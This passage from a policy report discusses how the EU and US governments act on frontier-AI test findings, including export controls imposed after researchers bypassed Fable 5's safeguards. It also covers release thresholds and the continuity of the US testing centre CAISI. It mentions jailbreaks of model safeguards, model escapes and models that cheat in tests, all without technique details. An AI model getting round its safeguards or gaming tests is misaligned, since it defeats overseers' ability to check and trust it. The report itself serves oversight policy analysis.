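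The Commission has answered its critics mostly by pointing to its powers and the enforcement it has begun. Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control. The Commission is willing to threaten companies in public, but this does not address the complaint about verification. It would need evidence to justify a recall, and most of its evidence still comes from the companies.

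### Slow enforcement and the Digital Services Act

In early October an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also attacked the Commission's record. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes wider criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Virkkunen replied to sceptics of regulation that the AI Act is a strong basis for dealing with such incidents and that the EU will keep enforcing it.

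Christoph compares the office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms had to follow its rules on risk and transparency from August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, less than four months later, and then against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks they still changed behaviour, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings.

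Compared with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the AI Office started quickly and then slowed down. It sent its first requests three weeks after it gained its powers. But after four months it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, while the Commission already had a formal case against X at the same stage under the DSA.

The difference is understandable. As Christoph points out, the officials who enforced the DSA had years of experience with competition cases and more colleagues. They could also see much of the evidence directly, because anyone with an account can look at a platform's design and posts, and outside researchers had studied both for years. The AI Office has to get its evidence from the companies it is investigating.

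The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, two years after opening the case. If the AI Office opened a case in January 2027 and took as long, it would decide in early 2029, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model several times. The Commission can act faster by accepting binding commitments. OpenAI could, for example, promise to keep dangerous tests off any network connected to the internet and to report every escape within two days. The office could begin checking that promise within weeks, without first settling whether the Act covered the break-in.

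## Getting technical findings to the people who decide

Suppose the testers in the two-week case finish on day nine. They have confirmed that the model can break into well-defended networks, and they have found a way around the safeguards that the company called sufficient. The model could still go on sale five days later as planned.

### Why a correct finding can change nothing

The testers might send their report to ten offices, none of which is responsible for acting on it. An official who doesn't have to make the decision can read the report, agree with it and assume that somebody else will call the company. A government can prevent this by naming one person who must decide by a fixed date what to do.

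That person also needs to know which results are bad enough to act on. If the testers needed 30 hours to get past the safeguards, the company will call the safeguards a success, but the testers may call them a failure. A minister without an agreed threshold will be tempted to ask for more tests until the release date has passed.

Testers may never convince a minister of their findings if they don't meet her in person, because she will probably trust an adviser or a chief executive she knows over a report from people she has never met. Even if she is convinced, she may have no suitable legal power. She can then ask the company to wait, or use a law written for another purpose, which may have the wrong effect on the model.

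### The executive order of 2 June

The US government ran into these problems in the summer of 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a White House ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological advantage.

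Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified test of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer.

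The order's text in the Federal Register lists officials the director should consult on that decision, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but nobody from the Commerce Department. NIST has a consulting role in designing the overall process, and the order does not mention CAISI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that officials had pushed to keep AI security work with the traditional security agencies.

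The order leaves two gaps in how alarming test results are handled. Its threshold covers only hacking, so a tester who found that a model could help design a pathogen would need another route. It also specifies who decides whether a model is covered, but not who decides what to do if a covered model proves dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

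### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong ones and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the order. Agencies had not yet written the framework Anthropic was supposed to follow.

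Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried over about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Four other officials, including the White House staff secretary and a deputy chief of staff, joined parts of the discussion. None of the seven officials tests models professionally. Bessent was Amazon's point of contact even though he does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

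According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that the NSA had seen Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, just a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

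On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Quartz (2026) reported that Trump personally authorised the restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

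Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. If Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter allowed Americans to keep using the model. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

The advantage of export controls was speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers them, told Congress in July that letters like the Anthropic one do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global reports that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. Reviewers might have delayed it by a few days, but they might also have asked to see the evidence.

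Accounts of that evidence differ widely. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, in which Fable 5 identified some software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. If Anthropic is right, the ban removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but CAISI could have repeated the comparison quickly.

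CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the ban. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. In a letter described by DW, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments.

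### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the government intervened before a model's release for the first time. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

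OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied with the government's request on 26 June but wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

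CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed, and the company announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official disputed this account, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. Later that month *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official again said that the government does not approve releases.

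Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. They briefed leading companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, drawing on reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

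Companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then get the right version, but they find flaws when changes are hardest to make. A mix of administration officials will run the review rather than a single agency. A tester with an alarming result could therefore face the same problem as in June, when several powerful people were involved and nobody had a defined responsibility to act on the tests.

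### Whether CAISI's findings counted

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the ban, and Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on it. Kessler, however, told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a representative pressed him on whether his own bureau had analysed those risks, he said that was CAISI's job. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no specific CAISI finding that supported the ban.

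Anthropic's later statement makes Kessler's answer harder to interpret. According to the company, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought this about the original safeguards on 12 June, the government imposed the ban against the judgement of its own testers. If CAISI reached this view afterwards, its work came too late to prevent the ban but may have helped end it. CAISI has not published its own account, so Anthropic's summary is weak evidence either way.

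CAISI's work probably mattered more in ending restrictions than in imposing them. It tested Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 before the government relented. But others wanted the restrictions lifted. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were pressing the Commerce Department to help restore access to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to Lutnick directly. A reassuring test result makes it easier for officials to do what they already want. There would be much better evidence of CAISI's influence if officials had followed a result they didn't welcome, but no such case has become public.

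The finding that prompted the government's strongest action of the summer came from Amazon, whose chief executive could reach senior officials directly. A CAISI tester who found the same flaw would have had to report it through NIST and the Commerce Department. The government was therefore quicker to act on Amazon's finding than on its own testers' work, even though Amazon invests in the developer concerned and develops AI itself.

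### A licensing system without rules, or an emergency response

Many critics think the government now effectively runs a licensing system for AI models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction of GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government was not targeting only Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

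The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that such a system invites favouritism. It gives the example that the government could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, also calls the emerging system arbitrary and burdensome, so the criticism does not come only from the president's opponents.

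The administration defends its actions as a response to an emergency. A company had just released a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and officials believed its safeguards had failed. Congress had given them no power designed for the situation. An official quoted by IAPP called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities, and that this did not signal a stricter approach in general. Both sets of restrictions ended within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

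The emergency explanation fits the ban on Fable 5 better than it fits what came later. Officials who think a dangerous model is already public have good reason to act before checking the details. But officials had known about GPT-5.6 for a month before they restricted it, which was long enough to write down what OpenAI had to show. By August they had a framework that still did not clearly define which models it covered. This looks like a standing practice, though a normal licensing system would tell applicants what to submit, how long a decision takes and how to appeal.

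The order does not require anyone to get permission, as the White House says, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's route. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but the government had just forced a competitor's product off the market.

Technical findings are also easier to ignore when the government denies that it approves releases. If there is officially no decision, nobody has to record which tests they relied on or explain why they overruled the testers. A minister who openly approves or refuses a release has to answer for ignoring a warning.

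### How UK AISI gets heard

UK AISI has no power over releases either, but its staff are closer to the people who would respond to a finding. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so the new director already knew the organisation that would handle a finding about hacking.

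Working with the Centre also gives Britain a useful way to respond to a finding about hacking, even if the developer releases the model anyway. Britain would need a different partner for findings about biological weapons, and might have no obvious partner for findings about a model escaping human control.

Close personal links have drawbacks. Someone who advises the prime minister and helps run the testing institute may hesitate to press an unwelcome finding on the person she advises. The link also disappears when either of them changes jobs. Transformer bases its case for the institute's influence mostly on who works with whom, and names no government decision that the institute's findings changed.

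In the clearest case of a UK AISI finding that led to action, the developer took the action. UK AISI and CAISI found weaknesses in the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, some before the models' release and some after, and Anthropic then strengthened the filters.

This worked because the people who received the finding could fix the problem themselves. Anthropic's engineers did not need a minister's decision or a legal order, and the company had invited the tests to find such flaws. The same approach would fail in the two-week case if the company disagreed with the testers, or if the flaw would take a month to fix and the company refused to postpone the release.

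### Experts who advise or experts who decide

If testers could block a release themselves, nobody could ignore their findings. The testers could act as soon as they had a result, without waiting for cabinet members to debate it. But testers who can measure a model's hacking ability do not necessarily know how much a delay would harm hospitals that need the same model to find flaws in their own systems. Elected politicians are better placed to make that trade-off, and voters can remove them if they make it badly. Testers with the power to block a product would also come under heavy pressure from its developer.

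Advisers find it easier to report bad news, because their report does not automatically take a product off the market. But officials can ignore the advice or never ask for it.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors separates testing from deciding, as the US government does in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. The plan would not force anyone to listen to the assessors.

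A government could also require the official who decides to read the testers' written findings first and record the reasons for any departure from them. In an emergency, the testers might have 24 hours to report. Under this rule, Lutnick could still have sent his letter to Anthropic, but he would have had to read CAISI's view of the Amazon finding first. The rule would add little work. An official determined to ignore the testers could satisfy it with one vague sentence, but a later inquiry could at least identify the official who wrote it.

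Whoever decides should probably be able to explain the decision in public. Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a bill to put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership, argues that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The case for the NSA is that it understands hacking and can work with classified evidence. A civilian agency could make the decision and still ask the NSA to run the secret tests.

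### Thresholds agreed in advance

Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current version scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could learn it.

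In June, such a scale would have prompted officials to ask whether weaker models could already do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. If they could, the finding would have scored low on the first criterion, and a ban would have been hard to justify. But the companies that write the scale have an interest in keeping the scores low. Governments can use the same questions, but they should decide for themselves what score is too high.

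Agreeing on a threshold before testing makes it harder for either side to move it afterwards. A company that accepted the threshold cannot easily argue later that a result crossing it is harmless, and officials cannot easily use a minor flaw to punish a company they dislike. The testers also know which results they should report to a senior official the same night.

A government that relies on a fixed threshold can make the wrong decision by chance. Suppose it acts when a model completes a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would reach that threshold 37 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 60 per cent would fall short of it 17 per cent of the time. With 40 attempts and a threshold of 20, these error rates fall to about 13 and 7 per cent, but the tests take four times as long.

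Thresholds also go out of date. As ordinary models improve, most new ones may cross a threshold that once seemed high, and officials may start to treat crossings as routine. Keeping the threshold secret, as the June order allows, makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below it. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold cannot plan a release around it or add safeguards in time.

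For these reasons, a result above a threshold should require an official to make a decision, but should not determine what that decision is. In the two-week case, the official might have to meet the testers and the company within two days, assess how reliable the result is, and choose a response.

### Responses between silence and a ban

Governments and companies have already used several responses milder than a ban. The table lists three, and the last row shows a full withdrawal for comparison.

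| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer to fix a flaw | Anthropic strengthens its filters after tests by CAISI and UK AISI | The developer can refuse or take too long |
| Add a stricter filter | Fable 5's new filter | It blocks some harmless work |
| Limit the release to selected users | GPT-5.6 goes to around 20 partners | Officials help choose who benefits |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every customer loses access at once |

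Milder responses matter because officials usually have to act before they are sure. Suppose testers find a flaw that, if it proves serious, would lead to $2 billion of damage. A private fix costs $10 million and prevents 30 per cent of the damage. A limited release costs $100 million and prevents 70 per cent, and a withdrawal costs $300 million and prevents 95 per cent. If *p* is the chance that the flaw is serious, the expected benefit of each response is

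*p* × share of damage prevented × $2 billion − cost of the response

The table shows which response has the highest expected benefit. The figures are only illustrative.

| Chance that the flaw is serious | Best response from the full range | Best response if a ban is the only option |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2–11% | Ask for a fix | Do nothing |
| 11–16% | Limit the release | Do nothing |
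| 16–40% | Limit the release | Withdraw the model |
| Above 40% | Withdraw the model | Withdraw the model |

A government that can only ban a model does too little when the chance is below 16 per cent and too much when it is between 16 and 40 per cent. A wider range of responses also makes better use of testers, because a finding too weak to justify a ban can still lead to action.

The main argument against milder responses is that officials may use them too often. Banning a popular product attracts attention, whereas a phone call asking a company to wait another week may not. The government can also repeat the request without having to justify it in court. Limited releases keep useful tools from defenders who are not on the list, and they may favour large companies that are already well connected in Washington.

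A few rules would reduce these risks. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. A restriction could end automatically after two weeks unless a named official renews it in writing. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the decision. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

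Court review would be slow in an emergency, particularly if the evidence is classified. A judge could let a short restriction take effect and examine the evidence while the restriction is in force. In the two-week case, an official with this authority could allow power companies and banks to use the model from day 14 while the developer repairs its safeguards. The testers would then try to break the safeguards again before anyone else gets access.

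## Keeping capacity through a change of administration: the case of CAISI

The official in the two-week case will want experienced testers, a working agreement with the developer, and files on its earlier models. Whether she has them depends partly on what the previous administration left behind. CAISI has had three names under two presidents, and some of what it built lasted much better than the rest.

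### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Days earlier, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which required some AI developers to report to the government. The department placed the institute inside NIST. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year, it had published joint results with its British counterpart on one model from each company.

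Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this did not abolish the institute, because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it. Kelly left within weeks, after about a year in the job, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. The administration took none of the institute's staff to the Paris AI summit in February, and Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people.

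In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", but also told the centre to keep commercial AI secure. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier ones.

CAISI had changed directors twice the month before. Accounts of how Collin Burns lost the post differ. According to Mitchell, the Commerce Department says it chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites the Washington Post's report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had by then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted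 use of its technology. In both accounts, senior officials reversed the appointment within days.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks before Fall left, was running it as well.

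The third name appeared that autumn. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general page on AI that NIST revised on 30 September 2026, already used the president's preferred term. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* linked to his meeting with AI company leaders the week before. On 8 November the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, cited two former officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not name the office, which may or may not be the new Force.

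### The reporting duty

The duty to report under Executive Order 14110 did not survive the change of administration. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their own safety tests. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

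A president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Repealing a finished rule would normally have required Trump's officials to go through ordinary rulemaking, which takes far longer. But Congress can use a simple majority to overturn rules finished in an outgoing president's last months, and Trump's party controlled both chambers. To avoid this, Biden's officials needed to finish the rule by about the summer of 2024, less than a year after the order. An administration that wants a reporting duty to outlast it has to start writing the rule almost at once or persuade Congress to pass a law.

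Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it in the same way. Since then, CAISI has had to ask for information that the Commerce Department briefly had the power to require.

### The staff who left and the staff who stayed

The February 2025 reports described planned cuts. The 497 people who were to lose their jobs made up about 15 per cent of NIST's workforce, which Fortune put at roughly 3,400. Axios wrote that the cuts would gut the institute but didn't say how many of its staff would go. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* said only that the institute's staff could face cuts. Neither report shows how many people the institute actually lost.

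New agencies are especially exposed to this kind of cut. Bloomberg Government reports that the administration was laying off probationary staff, who are typically in their first year or two in a job. The institute was 15 months old in February 2025, so almost everyone it had recruited from outside government could have been on probation. An agency that hires quickly before an election gains expertise, but the next government can easily dismiss the new employees.

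In the summer of 2026, however, Transformer still described the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety. The damage was more visible in the centre's leadership. NIST had a similar problem. Its notice announcing the change to CAISI (NIST, 2025) lists six officials with acting titles, including the chief counsel and the chief financial officer. Acting managers can keep an office running, but they may hesitate to sign a five-year contract or defend a tester against a minister.

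The centre would lose knowledge through ordinary turnover even if no politician interfered. If 30 per cent of the staff leave every year, 24 per cent of the original staff remain after a four-year presidential term (0.7⁴). If five people read a confidential report at the start of the term, the chance that none of them is still there at the end is 25 per cent (0.76⁵). With the 19 readers in the earlier plan for the two-week case, it is about 0.5 per cent. These figures assume that people leave independently, but a new administration can dismiss a whole team at once. Having more people read each report therefore helps most against ordinary resignations, while written records help against mass dismissals as well.

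### The agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements with developers have lasted longer than its directors. It had agreements with two developers in 2024 and with five by May 2026. NIST says the renegotiated versions reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan, but does not say which terms changed. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer, but testing continued.

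The agreements survived because both sides still wanted them. Developers get expert criticism of their safeguards and a contact in government, and officials see models before anyone else does. The best evidence that this exchange can withstand political conflict is that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model in June 2026, after the Pentagon had called the company a risk and the White House had reportedly removed a director for having worked at Anthropic.

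But such continuity is risky for developers. Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models and information with an administration that was broadly friendly to it, and the next one was not. The company could stop sharing, but officials would still know what they had already learned. A developer that expects relations to worsen might tell a friendly government less, which would hurt that government too.

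An agreement could reduce this fear by stating that, if either side ends it, everything the government has already received remains confidential. It could also require 90 days' notice of termination, so that a new director has time to read the file before deciding. The current agreements appear to favour flexibility. NIST says CAISI drafted them to respond rapidly to advances in AI, and agreements that are easy to adapt to new models are usually also easy for a new administration to change.

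### Who holds the earlier disclosures

The 2024 agreements were with the institute, which has stayed inside NIST under all three names. Its files therefore never had to move to another agency, and records often go missing in such moves. Federal law also forbids agencies from destroying records without the National Archives' approval. When NIST announced the renegotiated agreements, it did not say whether the old terms still protect what Anthropic and OpenAI handed over in 2024.

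Any reports that companies made under Executive Order 14110 went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the survey, rather than to the institute. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. The bureau also administers export controls, including the ones that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, so any developer that answered in 2024 was giving information to an office that could later restrict its products.

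The informal link to the White House creates a newer record-keeping problem. When a president leaves, agency files stay with the agency, but the records of the president's closest advisers go to the National Archives under the Presidential Records Act, and the next administration has to request them. Some White House offices follow the agency rule and others the Presidential Records Act, so it matters which office CAISI's staff now report to. If a tester briefs a presidential adviser by phone and the adviser writes the only note of the conversation, CAISI's next director may never see it.

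Good records matter more for AI tests than for many other kinds of government work. If CAISI tested a model through an API and the developer later retired the model, nobody can repeat the test. The file is then the only evidence of what the model could do, so it should include the prompts, tools and token limits as well as the score. For each disclosure, CAISI also needs a one-page note that lists the terms on which the developer shared it, who read it, what they concluded and what they would ask next.

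### A narrower mission

In June 2025 Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, which the America First Policy Institute summarises as writing security guidelines, testing models under voluntary agreements, comparing American and foreign AI, looking for backdoors, coordinating with other agencies, and representing American interests abroad. NIST's page for the centre under its newest name lists the same six, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming evidently changed very little about the centre's official job.

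In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the first renaming more than cosmetic because the administration moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The centre now has to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which could strain its relations with the EU AI Office. Biden's officials had wanted a broader programme, and a 2024 presidential memorandum asked the institute to arrange voluntary tests for discrimination and bias as well as for dangers to national security. The America First Policy Institute objects to that request but accepts that the centre never worked on diversity initiatives, so Trump's officials mostly removed plans rather than existing work.

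The change most likely to affect confidential disclosures is the instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. This clearly covers a developer's warning that its model can write malware, but less obviously covers a warning that a model has become harder to monitor. The centre's staff have given that subject some attention, since its research blog has discussed models that cheat in tests.

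### The case that little was lost

CAISI's daily work was probably less chaotic than its renaming and the resignations suggest. Two people familiar with its role told Transformer that it continued to test frontier models and do research as it had since the Biden administration. MeriTalk likewise reports that CAISI survived the transition with a new name and mission statement.

This argument is strong for testing. A developer that worked with the institute in 2024 could still find expert testers there in 2026 and give them an unreleased model. The count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is weaker evidence, because NIST does not say how many took place before January 2025 or how thorough each one was, and a centre that had lost half its experts could still complete many short tests.

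The argument is much weaker for everything that happens after the test, because an organisation can keep its testers and still become less useful to the officials who need their results. The centre lost its legal means of getting information from developers it had no agreement with. In June 2026, when the White House decided what to do about Anthropic, the centre had nobody with a secure position to argue for its findings. That month the administration also stopped it from publishing assessments, at least temporarily.

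### How Britain's institute changed governments

Britain's institute also began in November 2023, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. Labour kept the institute after winning the election of July 2024, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick announced similar changes to the American institute's name and priorities four months later.

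But UK AISI kept growing without a founding statute, so a statute cannot be essential to surviving an election. Permanent leadership may not be essential either, since the institute has had an interim director of its own since September 2025.

The British civil service probably helped, because nearly all officials stay when the government changes, whereas a new American president fills about 4,000 political posts. Labour also had no equivalent of Executive Order 14110 to revoke, because Sunak had not imposed any legal duties.

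Labour was also an unusually friendly successor. Its manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, so it had no reason to dismantle the body that tested them. Trump, by contrast, had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. The British case shows that an institute can survive a handover between parties that both want it, but a handover to a party that did not want it would be a much harder test.

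### What the House bill would protect

In 2024, before Trump returned to office, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by voice vote that would have given the institute a legal basis, according to MeriTalk. A bipartisan House task force made a similar recommendation, but that Congress ended without passing such a law.

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has gone further in the House than any other current attempt. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later. The text prepared for that vote, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". This would be the center's fourth name, but it would restore the initials CAISI. The table compares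 that text with the main disruptions since 2025.

| What happened | Would the bill have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The federal reporting duty ended | No | Developers' participation would stay voluntary |
| NIST planned to cut staff | No | The bill does not restrict dismissals |
| Lutnick changed the name and mission | Mostly | Congress would set both |
| Burns lost the directorship within days | No | The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term |
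| The centre stopped publishing assessments | Probably not | The director may publish but does not have to |
| The directorship stayed vacant after July | No | The three-month deadline covers only the first appointment |
| Officials were asked to report informally to the White House | No | The bill does not forbid it |

A statute would therefore have protected the centre's mission well but its people hardly at all. The text has other useful provisions. It would entitle the director to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which might have helped in June 2026. It would also require the commerce secretary to report to Congress every year on matters including gaps in the centre's staff.

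Developers would get stronger confidentiality. What they gave the centre would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could not publish it without their consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate a company's related activities. This last rule should make developers more candid, but it could also limit how officials can respond to what they learn. In the two-week case, the company might argue that the government could not delay the release because of the company's own warning to the centre. Congress should make clear that the government can still act on its own test results and in an emergency.

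The bill also does not transfer the existing centre's staff, agreements or files to the new one, which the commerce secretary must "establish" within 60 days. The bill's confidentiality rule covers information that companies provide for the new centre's duties, so it may not cover what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2024. A short clause that transferred the staff, agreements and files and extended the same protection to older material would fix both problems.

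The protection would also be temporary, because the new section expires five years after it becomes law. If Congress passed it in December 2026, it would cover the change of president in January 2029 but lapse in December 2031, the year before the 2032 presidential election. The bill authorises money through fiscal year 2032, but most of that year would fall after the centre's legal basis had expired.

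### The other bills

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced their own bill in February 2026. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) says the bill would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and build testing facilities with the national laboratories. U.S. Congress' *S. 3952* (2026) lists another senator from each party as a co-sponsor.

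Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan's discussion draft of 2 June, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would put CAISI into law alongside much wider rules on frontier AI. According to FedScoop, it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, but only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, half the period covered by the committee's bill. After the draft stalled, its sponsors began trying to pass parts of it separately.

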